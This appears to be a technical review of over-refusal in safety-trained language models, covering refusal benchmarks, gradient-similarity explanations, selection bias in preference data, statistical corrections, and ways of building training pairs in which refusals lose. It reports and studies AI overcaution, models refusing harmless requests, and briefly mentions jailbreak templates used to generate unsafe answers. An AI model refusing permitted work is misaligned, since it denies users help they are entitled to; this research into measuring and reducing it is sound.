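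A model's refusal rate can depend heavily on the prompts used to test it. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 33% of the prompts that *RefusalBench*, an online leaderboard, classes as benign, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 4% and GLM-5 refused none. The 33% is over 100 times the rate in Anthropic's test of the same model. Both numbers are correct, but a rate close to zero on a developer's test does not mean that refusals are rare for users in every field.

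Many of the blocks users now see come from separate safeguards. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers saw Claude Fable 5 hand over to an older model on about 8% of one set of tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. In August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards, cutting the number of blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

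Anthropic states that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. If Fable blocks a request that Mythos answers, the cause is therefore probably a safeguard, not the policy's training data.

### Prompts that the model already confuses

The strongest alternative to selection as an explanation for excessive refusal is that language models treat harmless and harmful prompts as similar before any safety training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* traces this to pretraining. When a model learns to refuse one prompt, its probability of refusing another changes roughly in proportion to how similar the two are for training purposes. The paper measures this similarity by comparing gradients, which describe how the model's output for each prompt responds to small changes in its parameters.

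One study compared 25 toxic prompts, 25 harmless prompts that look toxic and 25 ordinary ones. The similarity between the toxic and the toxic-looking prompts was high from the start and stayed fairly stable during safety training, so the training had not created it. Early in one run, even an ordinary prompt about how hurricanes form reached a refusal probability of about 10%.

However, the measure has a weakness. Toxic-looking prompts were also more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to one another, and resemblance to harmful requests does not explain this. The researchers suggest that this similarity is another flaw left by pretraining.

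Their main experiment is more convincing. Before the safety training, they added a stage that taught the model to internally separate 250 toxic-looking prompts from 500 toxic ones. The safety training then used the same 20,000 instructions and 1,000 refusals as before. The table gives refusal rates on three sets of harmless prompts not used in the added stage.

| Model | Stage added | OR-Bench | OKTest | PHTest | Safe responses to toxic prompts |
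|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 28% | 25% | 25% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Yes | 17% | 14% | 14% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 66% | 13% | 20% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 29% | 6% | 9% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 41% | 11% | 15% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | 15% | 8% | 10% | 91% |

Overrefusal fell by between a quarter and nearly two thirds, although the number and wording of the refusals stayed the same. Safety changed little in the larger models and improved in the smallest. The extra stage somewhat reduced Llama's general ability. For example, its score on a difficult set of science questions fell from 56% to 51%.

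This shows that the mix of refusals cannot by itself determine how often a model refuses harmless prompts, but not that the mix is unimportant. The model learned to refuse from the safety data, and similarity determined how far those refusals spread. The safety data paired toxic prompts with refusals but included no toxic-looking prompts with helpful answers, so the model had no examples of where to stop refusing. The added stage supplied some of that missing information by labelling 250 prompts as different from the toxic ones.

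### Refusals despite correct labels

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) ask in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* why a model refuses harmless prompts even when its training data include such prompts with helpful answers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, they found that the internal states for harmful prompts and for harmless ones that look toxic were visibly separate at the 13th layer but overlapped more in later layers. Some of the information needed to tell the prompts apart was present midway through the network. But the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of states that have many more dimensions, so prompts that overlap in it may still differ in other ways.

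Their second explanation concerns the training steps. For a harmless prompt, define the margin

m = ln P(refusal) − ln P(helpful answer).

A small training step on harmful prompts changes m on a harmless prompt in proportion to how much more closely the step aligns with the update that would teach the model to refuse the harmless prompt than with the one that would teach it to help. Chen and colleagues found that steps from different harmful prompts pointed in similar directions, so their effects added up. These steps also resembled the refusing update more than the helpful one. Training on harmful prompts can therefore raise m on a harmless prompt even when every label is correct. Repetitive refusals probably strengthen this effect, which fits Kim and Kim's finding that 15 varied refusal statements caused fewer false refusals than one fixed statement.

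To test a remedy, Chen and colleagues trained three chat models on 500 correctly labeled examples: 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 toxic-looking ones. In one version they used ordinary fine-tuning. In another they removed, from each step on a toxic-looking prompt, the part along the ten main directions of the refusal steps, and added a loss that pushed the internal states of harmful and toxic-looking prompts apart. The table shows how often the models failed to comply with harmless prompts.

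| Model | Training | XSTest | OR-Bench (hard prompts) | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | None added | 30% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemma-7B | Ordinary | 19% | 42% | 25% |
| Gemma-7B | Modified | 8% | 30% | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | None added | 20% | 74% | 24% |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary | 10% | 34% | 8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Modified | 5% | 23% | 3% |
| Llama-2-13B | None added | 25% | 80% | 28% |
| Llama-2-13B | Ordinary | 10% | 41% | 6% |
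| Llama-2-13B | Modified | 7% | 27% | 3% |

The modified training reduced overrefusal further on the same data without a loss of safety, so the way a model learns matters. But all three models had already received safety training, and their developers' data may have caused the refusals that remained. For the Llama models, the experiment shows only that 100 correct examples do not remove all overrefusal. Gemma's result on OR-Bench comes closer to showing that correct examples create overrefusal, because ordinary training raised failures from 38% to 42% even though some of the 100 toxic-looking examples came from the same benchmark. But the rise is small, and failures on the other two tests fell.

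The method is also only an indirect test of the explanation. Under that explanation, steps on harmful prompts cause the excessive refusals, but Chen and colleagues left those steps unchanged to protect safety and altered the steps on toxic-looking prompts instead.

### How much selection can explain

Raising a bonus that is the same for every refusal makes a model refuse more harmless prompts and comply with fewer harmful ones. If models differed only in the size of this bonus, those with more overrefusal would show less harmful compliance. But Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between overrefusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.03).

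DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench and complied with 29.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B had rates of 0.80% and 0.16%. If we treat all prompts of one kind as alike, a uniform bonus for refusing that was large enough to bring DeepSeek's harmful compliance down to Qwen's level would make DeepSeek refuse about 41% of the harmless prompts. Qwen must therefore be better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, and a uniform bonus cannot produce that difference.

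The lack of correlation between overrefusal and harmful compliance is weaker evidence than it looks. One model, Airavata-7B, did badly on both measures. Recalculating from the published OR-Bench rates without it gives a correlation of about −0.4, and a negative correlation is what we would expect if models differed only in how readily they refuse. The two judge models also agreed far better on overrefusal (r = 0.99) than on harmful compliance (r = 0.36), and noisy measurements tend to hide a correlation. Models probably differ both in how readily they refuse and in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and selection by outcome mainly affects how readily they refuse.

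Al Hasan and Biswas also found that refusal habits varied less within a model family than between families, although the differences were not statistically significant with so few generations per family. They attribute the pattern to post-training. Shared data could explain it, but so could shared annotation guidelines, refusal templates or training methods.

Selection and its rival causes can contribute to the same overrefusal, so the shares removed by addressing each one separately can add up to more than 100%. In the Huawei experiment, separating the prompts removed up to nearly two thirds of the overrefusal. Leaving out the 1,000 refusals might also have removed most of it, while making the model less safe.

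Selection in the broad sense, where the training data contain many refusals of harmful prompts and few helpful answers to similar harmless ones, is therefore probably a major cause of overrefusal in the smaller open models that researchers have retrained. The argument that outcome-dependent selection produces the bonus b is mostly theoretical. Nobody appears to have varied the share of compliance wins kept, trained a policy on each resulting reward model and counted its refusals. For commercial models with overrefusal rates below 1% on their developers' tests, any remaining bonus must be small, or something else must offset it on those prompts.

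An experiment could separate the two causes by including harmless requests that contain no alarming words but for which annotators sometimes accept a refusal, such as questions the model may lack the information to answer. Confusion with harmful prompts should have little effect on these requests, whereas a uniform bonus for refusals would make the policy decline more of them.

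## Correcting the estimate with known shares and weights

If outcome-dependent selection has raised the scores of refusals by b, a developer who knows b can remove the increase without collecting new training pairs. The two standard methods in econometrics are prior correction, which adjusts the fitted model, and weighting, which changes how much each example counts during the fit.

### Subtracting b from refusals

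King and Zeng write prior correction in terms of two shares. Let τ be the share of cases in the population and ȳ their share in the sample. The researcher fits an ordinary logistic regression and then subtracts

ln[((1 − τ)/τ) · (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

from the intercept. This is the same b as before, calculated from shares instead of keeping probabilities.

Applying the formula to preference pairs is a derivation, as are the mixed-pair calculations that follow. In the example where the team kept one compliance win in eight, refusals won 20% of the mixed pairs on harmless prompts before selection and two thirds afterwards. The formula gives ln(4 × 2) = ln 8, or 2.08. A Bradley–Terry reward model has no intercept, so the developer subtracts 2.08 from the score of every refusal. On the harmless prompts, this brings the refusal's score back down from 2.58 to 0.5, below the helpful answer's 1.9.

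To do this while training a policy, the developer needs a classifier that recognises refusals. Any refusal that the classifier misses keeps its bonus of 2.08, so the policy would tend to learn exactly those refusals. It is safer to make the correction while training the reward model. Fithian and Hastie note that subtracting b after the fit is equivalent to fitting with an offset, a fixed number added to the log-odds of each example. For a mixed pair, the loss becomes

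−ln σ(r(refusal) − r(compliance) + b) if the refusal won, and

−ln σ(r(compliance) − r(refusal) − b) if the compliant answer won.

The offset accounts for the extra refusal wins, so those wins do not distort the scores. After training, the developer drops the offset and uses only the scores.

An offset also works for some selection rules whose effect is not the same as a bonus for refusals. In the earlier example with partial refusals, annotators liked a full refusal, a partial refusal and a compliant answer equally, but the team kept only one in eight of the pairs in which the less cautious answer won. With equal numbers of the three comparisons, the reward model scores full refusals 3.07 above compliance and partial refusals 1.53 above it. Subtracting 2.08 from both kinds of refusal leaves full refusals 0.99 too high and partial refusals 0.55 too low. Adding 2.08 to the more cautious answer's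 score inside the loss correctly gives all three answers equal scores.

### Weighting each pair

Manski and Lerman instead multiply each example's contribution to the log-likelihood by its population share divided by its sample share. For the harmless prompts, the weights are 0.2/0.667 = 0.3 for refusal wins and 0.8/0.333 = 2.4 for compliance wins. The 800 refusal wins then count as 240 and the 400 compliance wins as 960, which restores the original 20:80 split. For the harmful prompts, the weights are 0.91 and 7.3. For both sets of prompts, a compliance win counts eight times as much as a refusal win.

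These weights restore the win shares for each kind of prompt, but not the mix of prompts. Harmless prompts supplied half the original mixed pairs but still have only a quarter of the total weight. Weights of 1 for every refusal win and 8 for every compliance win would restore both. Restoring the mix matters if the reward model has to compromise between the two kinds of prompt.

Unequal weights usually make a sample less informative than its size suggests. A common measure is the effective sample size,

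(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

With weights of 0.3 and 2.4 in the proportions above, 3,000 harmless pairs have an effective size of about 1,515. The formula suits simple averages of quantities that vary equally among refusal wins and compliance wins, such as, perhaps, prompt length. It understates the precision of the score gap because the weights depend on the outcome. If the reward model can fit any gap on harmless prompts, weighting and prior correction give the same gap, with a standard error of 0.039 when b is known. Matching that precision would take about 4,170 randomly sampled mixed pairs.

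Weighting and prior correction give different estimates when the model is less flexible. King and Zeng report that weighting is slightly less efficient. Suppose the reward model includes a feature that has no effect on preferences, with one coefficient for both harmless and harmful prompts. In the one-in-eight data, the variance of the estimated coefficient is about 32% higher with weights of 1 and 8 than with prior correction. More than 60% of the weighted estimate's variance comes from the 50 pairs in which compliance won on a harmful prompt.

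In return, weighting is more robust to misspecification. In Fithian and Hastie's oatmeal example, prior correction leaves the coefficient at −0.83 with equal numbers of cases and controls. In a large sample, weighting recovers the full population's 1.4 whatever the ratio, because the weighted sample matches the population's make-up. Similarly, if a reward model cannot fit every preference, weighting would give the best compromise fit to the original comparisons.

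King and Zeng prefer weighting in most cases when the population share is known. They warn that the usual standard errors are badly wrong under weighting. This problem matters less for reward models because developers rarely compute standard errors for them.

Weights are not always needed. In *Data Collection, Weighting, and Modeling Techniques to Estimate Unbiased Population Parameters*, a paper on travel surveys, Robbennolt, Pendyala and Bhat explain that if selection depends only on observed explanatory variables, a correct model gives estimates with lower variance without weights. A team that adds red-team prompts and keeps every label therefore has no reason to weight them if its reward model can tell the prompts apart. Weights cannot replace outcomes that are missing from the sample, as when a team has discarded every compliance win.

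### Auditing 400 random pairs

A team that recorded its keeping probabilities can calculate b directly. Many teams will not have that record, for instance because they bought pairs from a contractor or merged several public datasets. They need the population share instead. King and Zeng note that it can come from a random sample that records only the outcome.

For refusals, the developer could draw prompts at random from ordinary traffic, generate two answers to each, and send annotators only the mixed pairs, in which exactly one answer is a refusal. This selection doesn't bias the estimate, because it depends on the answers and not on which one the annotator prefers. If the model refuses 1% of harmless prompts, about 2% of the pairs are mixed, so the developer would need about 20,000 prompts to get 400 mixed pairs, but only 400 labels.

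Suppose refusals win 80 of the 400 pairs. The standard error of the log-odds is

√(1/80 + 1/320) = 0.125,

so the 95% margin is about ±0.25. The true share then lies between about 16% and 24%, and b between 1.83 and 2.33. This is precise enough to remove most of a shift of 2.08.

Rarer outcomes need larger audits. If refusals win 2% of the comparisons, 400 pairs contain about eight refusal wins and the margin of error grows to ±0.70. Reducing it to ±0.25 would take about 3,300 pairs.

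The precision needed also depends on the policy's training. On a request where annotators are evenly split and the starting model refuses 1% of the time, leaving 0.25 of the bonus in place raises the refusal rate to 1.3% at β = 1 and to 11% at β = 0.1. King and Zeng have also adapted their methods to cases where researchers know only a range for the population share. A developer could similarly train the policy with the lowest and highest plausible values of b and compare the refusal rates.

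One audit of all prompts is enough only if the team selected at the same ratio on all of them. Suppose it kept one compliance win in eight on harmless prompts but every pair on harmful ones. Refusals won 55% of all mixed pairs before selection and 84.6% afterwards, so the formula gives a b of 1.50. The true values are 2.08 on harmless prompts and 0 on harmful ones. Subtracting 1.50 from every refusal's reward leaves refusals of harmless prompts 0.58 too high. It also cuts refusals' lead over compliance on harmful prompts from 2.20 to 0.69, as if annotators had preferred refusing only two times in three instead of nine in ten.

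The developer therefore needs a share for each kind of prompt that the team treated differently. If the team filtered by alarming words, the audit has to separate prompts with those words from prompts without them, even if some other division seems more natural. At 400 labels per group, ten groups would need about 4,000 labels.

### Selecting pairs with a pilot model

A team with more labelled pairs than it wants to train on can select them by a better method than a fixed ratio. Fithian and Hastie propose local case-control sampling, which starts by fitting a rough pilot model to a small sample. The researcher then keeps each example with probability |y − p̃(x)|, the size of the pilot's error, where y is the outcome (1 or 0) and p̃(x) is the pilot's predicted probability of a 1.

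Suppose the pilot correctly predicts that refusals win 20% of the mixed pairs on harmless prompts and 90% on harmful ones. On harmless prompts, the team keeps 80% of the refusal wins and 20% of the compliance wins. On harmful prompts, it keeps 10% of the refusal wins and 90% of the compliance wins. The table compares this scheme with keeping one compliance win in eight. The standard errors are for the log-odds that a refusal wins, after correction with the known keeping probabilities.

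| Design | Pairs kept | Refusal and compliance wins, harmless | Refusal and compliance wins, harmful | Standard error, harmless | Standard error, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 8,000 | 800 and 3,200 | 3,600 and 400 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| One compliance win in eight | 4,850 | 800 and 400 | 3,600 and 50 | 0.061 | 0.142 |
| Local case-control | 2,000 | 640 and 640 | 360 and 360 | 0.056 | 0.075 |

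Local case-control sampling gives more precise estimates on both kinds of prompt using fewer than half as many pairs. The one-in-eight rule does badly on harmful prompts because it discards compliance wins, which were already scarce there.

In the smaller sample, refusals win half the comparisons on every kind of prompt. To recover the true log-odds, the developer adds back the pilot's log-odds, which are −1.39 for harmless prompts and 2.20 for harmful ones. Fithian and Hastie prove that the estimate's variance is exactly twice what the full dataset would give if the model is correct and the pilot is consistent and independent of the data. A version that keeps more examples can reduce the excess variance to 20%.

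If the model is misspecified, the method still finds the best fit to the population, as long as the pilot does too. *Surprise sampling* (Shen, Chen and Yu, 2020) removes the condition on the pilot by weighting each example by the inverse of the probability of keeping it. The resulting estimates stay consistent even when the pilot is poor and the model is wrong.

As with rare user feedback, though, inverse weights can become very large. A keeping probability of 1 in 1,000 gives a weight of 1,000. In *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021) instead add the logarithm of the keeping probability to the model as an offset, which in this case has a magnitude of only 6.9. They prove that with rare events, the offset estimate never has a higher variance than the weighted one, as long as the model is correct. Choosing between the offset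 and weighting is the same as choosing between prior correction and Manski and Lerman's weights, except that the keeping probabilities vary from one example to the next.

### Weights in large neural networks

Statisticians developed these methods for models with far fewer parameters than examples. A large neural network can memorise its training data, and its predicted probabilities then no longer match the shares in those data.

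Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, with 5,000 training images of each. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared in ordinary networks. Byrd and Lipton found the same when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. Flipping 5% of the image labels at random made little difference, because the networks could memorise the wrong labels too.

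The reason lies in the shape of the loss. For an example that the model already classifies correctly by a wide margin z, the logistic loss is close to e^(−z). Multiplying it by 8 gives

8 · e^(−z) = e^(−(z − 2.08)),

so a weight of 8 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 2.08. If the network can fit every label, it keeps lowering the loss by increasing all the margins, and a fixed 2.08 eventually becomes negligible. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of why the effect fades.

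Discarding examples, by contrast, did change the networks' predictions in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, and weighting the remaining examples did not undo the change. In a reward model trained to the same point, selection would therefore shift the scores, and weighting, the standard remedy, would fail to shift them back. A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored some of the weights' effect, but the size of that effect then depended on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to population shares.

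Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the problem to the loss rather than the size of the network. They replace the logistic loss with one that falls more slowly as the margin z grows, for instance like 1/z. A weight of 8 then has the same effect as dividing the margin by 8, which still matters when margins are large. In tests on images, their weighted loss improved accuracy by up to 9% over the usual weighted loss. This remedy would be awkward for a reward model, because minimising the new loss no longer makes the score gap equal the log-odds that one answer wins, and training with a KL penalty depends on the size of that gap.

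Corrections that subtract a constant have the same weakness. Machine-learning researchers call this method logit adjustment. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon et al. (2021) apply it to classification problems with many rare classes, shifting each class's score according to how often the class occurs, either after training or inside the loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues point out that such shifts are also ineffective without regularisation or early stopping. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) states that logit adjustment is unbiased only if the unadjusted model reproduces the probabilities in its training data.

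A developer can check that condition on held-out pairs from the selected data. If refusals win 67% of the pairs in which the reward model gives them a 67% chance, subtracting b should work. If the model is overconfident, subtracting b will not fully correct the estimate.

Corrections probably work for reward models, because developers commonly train them for a single pass over the data. The BERT models with the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, whereas fine-tuning usually lasts three or four. Annotators also disagree about very similar pairs, and a model that sees each pair once has little chance to memorise the disagreements.

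Wang, Zhang and Wang provide some evidence from a neural network trained in one pass to predict clicks on advertisements, using data from a set of more than 0.3 trillion records. Their log-odds correction ranked the test examples better than inverse weights did. However, a ranking measure doesn't change when every prediction shifts by the same amount, so the test shows that the correction uses the data efficiently, but not that it restores the right overall level.

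*Prior2Posterior* (2024) suggests a correction for a model that has not learned its training shares exactly. It averages the model's predictions to estimate the shares the model has in effect learned, then adjusts for those. In image recognition, this improved the accuracy of existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points. A developer could do something similar with the random audit by subtracting the constant that makes the predicted number of refusal wins equal the actual number. This requires neither b nor a record of how the team selected its pairs. If the reward model has learned the bonus only partly, the constant will be smaller than b.

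Nobody appears to have tested prior correction or Manski and Lerman's weights on a reward model trained with selected refusals. Apart from work on user feedback, the nearest experiment is by Ackermann and colleagues, who weighted old pairs to match the current policy's answers. In one comparison on summarisation, the policy beat the reference summaries 59.6% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning. Measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy, without any weights, raised this to 67.5%. The full method, which also retrains the reward model with weights, reached 68.6% with two stages of training and 71.7% with three. Each figure comes from a single run. The flattened weights were nearly equal, so the experiment provides little evidence about weights as far apart as 0.3 and 2.4.

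### A deliberate preference for refusing

All these corrections assume that the shift is a mistake, but a team may have wanted it. Helping someone poison another person does far more harm than refusing a harmless question, so a careful developer might want the model to refuse even when refusing is probably not the better answer.

Decision theory supports this reasoning. Let p be the probability that a refusal is the better answer. Suppose that helping when the model should have refused costs C times as much as refusing when it should have helped. The expected cost of helping is C · p and that of refusing is 1 − p, so refusing is cheaper when

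ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln C > 0.

A bonus of b = ln C changes which answer scores higher in exactly this way. Keeping one compliance win in eight therefore treats unwarranted help as eight times as bad as an unwarranted refusal. For requests about poisons, a factor of eight may be too low.

The one-in-eight rule treats a mistaken answer to a harmless prompt as being as bad as a mistaken answer to a harmful one. When an annotator prefers a refusal to an answer about Python processes, the answer may be confusing or wrong, but it does not help anyone commit a crime. Suppose that mistakenly helping is really 8 times as bad as mistakenly refusing on harmful prompts but only equally bad on harmless ones, with refusals winning 90% and 20% of comparisons as before. If each mistaken refusal counts as a loss of 1, then for every 100 harmless prompts, helping gives a loss of 20 and refusing a loss of 80. The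 bonus makes the reward model score refusals higher on these prompts, which quadruples the loss. For every 100 harmful prompts, refusing gives a loss of 10 and helping a loss of 720, but the reward model would have scored refusals higher even without the bonus.

Treating unwarranted help as the worse error does matter when the model cannot reliably distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Let h be the probability that a prompt is harmful. If the two errors are equally bad, refusing is the better choice once h exceeds the 43% calculated earlier. If unwarranted help is eight times as bad on harmful prompts only, the threshold falls to about 8%. If it is eight times as bad on every prompt, the model should refuse even if h is zero.

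A developer who wants the 8% threshold could remove b and explicitly penalise harmful compliance in proportion to the estimated probability of harm. The developer could also confine the selection to harmful prompts, though a reward model that does not reliably distinguish them from harmless ones would still apply part of the bonus to harmless prompts. An explicit penalty has the advantage that other people can see it and argue about its size, whereas few people would recognise a rule for discarding pairs as a decision about how heavily to penalise harmful compliance.

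When the AI company Cohere trained its Command A model, it divided its safety data into prompts the model should refuse and prompts it should answer, so that it could balance the two differently during training. According to *Command A* (2025), this division was crucial. Cohere taught refusals mainly by having the model imitate written examples, and used preference pairs to reinforce helpfulness. The preference pairs were crucial for limiting overrefusal but less efficient at making the model safer.

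### Which population to correct for

The developer has to choose which population the share in these formulas describes. Ordinary traffic is the obvious choice, but it can change in response to the model. Suppose 2% of the prompts with a certain wording are harmful. This is below the 8% threshold, so the model should help. If people with bad intentions discover that this wording works, they will use it more often. Once more than 8% of these prompts are harmful, the model should refuse, but an audit of last month's traffic would still show 2%.

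Correcting for the worst case would subject ordinary users to refusals meant for attackers, who may already have moved on to another wording. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* notes that logit adjustment works with any target shares, not only balanced ones. A developer could therefore score the same requests twice, once with the shares expected in ordinary traffic and once with those expected in a plausible attack, and have people review any request that is answered under one set of scores and refused under the other. This requires an estimate of what attackers will send, and red-team prompts supply one only if the testers behave like real attackers.

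Some researchers account for the uncertainty during training. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) considers policies deployed to users whose preferences differ from those in the training data. Distributionally robust methods optimise for the worst case among populations close to the training population, so the developer still has to decide how much those populations may differ from it. With refusals, the worst case might be many more attackers or many more nurses asking about overdoses.

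The population of answers also changes as the policy moves away from the starting model. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows in theory that preference data closer to the current policy's answers can reduce the resulting errors, though it gives no rule for how many labels to buy. A developer who repeats the random audit with answers from the latest policy would get a more relevant share.

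The choice of population matters more when people disagree more. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) trained a reward model on data from users with different goals, in which the majority favoured one goal and supplied ten times as much data as the others. The reward model overrated what the majority wanted, but it still scored safe behaviour, which all the users preferred, above unsafe behaviour. By the same logic, almost any choice of population would lead a reward model to favour refusing to help with a poisoning. For a question about how intruders get into corporate networks, the result could depend on how many security engineers the developer includes in the population.

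## Changing the data so that refusals also lose

Reweighting cannot replace comparisons that nobody collected, so developers mostly create the missing ones. The table sorts comparisons between a refusal and another answer into four cells and shows what each contains in a typical safety dataset.

| | Refusal chosen | Refusal rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | Full: a refusal beats a harmful answer | Nearly empty: a bare refusal loses to a safe answer that offers more |
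| Harmless prompt | Nearly empty: a refusal beats a wrong or invented answer | Often empty: a helpful answer beats a refusal |

The bottom right cell matters most for overrefusal. General helpfulness data provide few examples for it, because models rarely refuse ordinary requests and both answers in a pair usually try to help. Classifier data can have a similar gap. Feng and colleagues found no refusal labelled harmful in WildGuardMix.

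### A gap in 1% of the data

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which this problem occurred. The researchers added human safety comparisons to a much larger set of comparisons about helpfulness. The safety data covered about 2,700 prompts that the model should refuse and as many that it should answer. For each prompt, annotators collected four answers and rated them from 1 to 7. The policy trained on the resulting reward model refused every harmless prompt in the test set.

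Mu and colleagues traced this to the answers the annotators had collected. The safety comparisons made up just 1% of the reward model's data. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among their low-rated answers, so winning refusals outnumbered losing ones by three to one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this ratio gives refusals a lead of ln 3, or 1.10, on any prompts the reward model cannot tell apart. The model actually scored refusals of harmless prompts about as highly as helpful answers on average. If all answers had scored equally, the refusal rate would not have changed, so the policy probably found refusals that scored above the average.

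To add comparisons in which refusals lose, the researchers replaced one of the poorer answers to every harmless prompt with a refusal from a handwritten list of about 50. The new policy no longer refused everything, and it still gave safe answers 99% of the time on OpenAI's automated test. But human evaluators found that it refused 15.3% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.9% for a policy trained only for helpfulness. The change also introduced a new sampling ratio, because every harmless prompt now had a losing refusal, however often a real model would refuse it.

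### Nvidia's pairs for both kinds of prompt

A more recent method includes, from the start, pairs in which a refusal is the rejected answer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on an open model, describes how the company built safety pairs for its reward model. For harmful prompts, the chosen answer is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. Nvidia obtained the unsafe answers by using jailbreak templates, or by asking models directly and having a classifier pick out the harmful replies. For harmless prompts, the chosen answer is a model's ordinary reply, checked for safety, and the rejected one is a refusal produced with "refusal prompt templates". The answers came from five open models, and Nvidia drew one chosen and one rejected answer at random from those that passed its filters.

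In these pairs, refusals always lose on harmless prompts and, where the safe answer is a refusal, always win on harmful ones. That suits a reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt. If it cannot, the share of refusal wins it learns is simply the share of harmful prompts in the training pairs. Suppose that 2% of the prompts in some group are harmful in ordinary use, but half of them are in the training data. The odds that a refusal wins rise from 2:98 to 1:1, an increase by a factor of 49. A developer would choose this factor deliberately only if unwarranted help were 49 times as bad as an unwarranted refusal. (The calculation assumes a Bradley–Terry model. Nvidia's reward model is a language model that reasons about two answers and writes out scores, so the exact factor does not carry over to it.)

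Another risk is that refusals written from the same templates may resemble one another, even though the templates appear to be instructions that make a model refuse rather than fixed texts. The winning refusals on harmful prompts come from different instructions, which for self-harm include a recommendation to mention suicide helplines. If the winning refusals are considerate and well explained while the losing ones are curt, a reward model could get every pair right without using the prompt, by scoring considerate refusals highest, curt ones lowest and everything else in between. It would then score a considerate refusal to explain how to kill a Python process above the correct command.

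Kim and Kim's experiment with "Thank you for asking!" suggests that models learn such markers easily. The 50 stock refusals in OpenAI's repair carry the same risk, which may explain part of the overrefusal that remained. A developer could reduce this risk by reusing the refusals that won on harmful prompts as the losing answers on harmless ones. The model would then need the prompt to tell whether a refusal should win.

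The prompts need the same care. Nvidia took its harmful prompts from four collections, two of them aimed at common jailbreak techniques, but its harmless prompts from only one. Phrasing typical of jailbreaks may therefore appear almost only with harmful requests. Nvidia's benchmark results for the finished model cover mathematics, coding, tool use and chat but not refusals, so they don't show how much the pairs reduced safety or prevented overrefusal.

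### Harmless twins of harmful prompts

Harmless prompts help most when they resemble the harmful ones. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta added adversarial prompts and borderline prompts, which are close to the limit of what is acceptable, to the preference data for direct preference optimization. It tracked both unsafe answers and false refusals, since a gain on one could hide a loss on the other. Borderline prompts provide examples of refusals losing in the cases a reward model is most likely to misjudge, but the people who write them also decide which requests count as acceptable. Safety filtering after training can also cancel their benefit. When Meta ran its separate safety filter on both prompts and answers, the largest model's false refusal rate roughly doubled.

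Xue and colleagues go further with their refusal triggers, deriving each harmless prompt from a particular harmful one. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on political requests in *Safety for Whom?*. They wanted a model that refuses to write propaganda or targeted persuasion but still answers factual questions about politics. Their method is called self-distillation because the model, Qwen3-8B, learns from answers it wrote itself.

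They began with about 40,000 harmful political prompts, each paired with a refusal, which corresponds to filling only the top left cell. Refusals of harmful political prompts rose from 9% to 85%, and unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. But refusals of the safe prompts in XSTest also rose, from 2% to 74%.

The researchers then compared different mixes of training data after the same number of passes. They made each mix by adding a batch to the existing data, so the larger mixes also had more training steps. One batch contained 5,000 harmless twins, which are harmless prompts that a generator wrote on the same subjects as harmful ones. In one pair from the test set, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one is a request to argue that the agency's enforcement of the policy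 was malicious.

The table shows the effect of adding the twins to a mix that already included 5,000 general harmless prompts. The twin columns give refusal rates on 1,539 held-out pairs, as judged by the WildGuard classifier. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a second model, trained on the same data mixes.

| Model | Twins in training | Harmless twins refused | Harmful twins refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
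|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 53.0% | 90.6% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 4.6% | 87.8% | 13.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No | 82.0% | 85.3% | 18.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 28.7% | 81.0% | 19.2% |

Overrefusal near the boundary fell by 48.3 percentage points in Qwen and 53.3 in the DeepSeek model. Recall, the share of harmful twins that the model refuses, fell by 2.9 and 4.4 points. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the twins prevented about 17 mistaken refusals for each correct refusal lost in Qwen, and about 12 in the DeepSeek model.

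The gain is much more certain than the loss in recall. When López-Ávila and colleagues repeated three Qwen runs with another random seed, overrefusal on the harmless twins changed by up to 6.5 points and recall by up to 3.1. Qwen's 2.9-point loss in recall could therefore be due to chance. Recall measures refusals rather than harm, and neither model gave more unsafe answers on the general safety tests.

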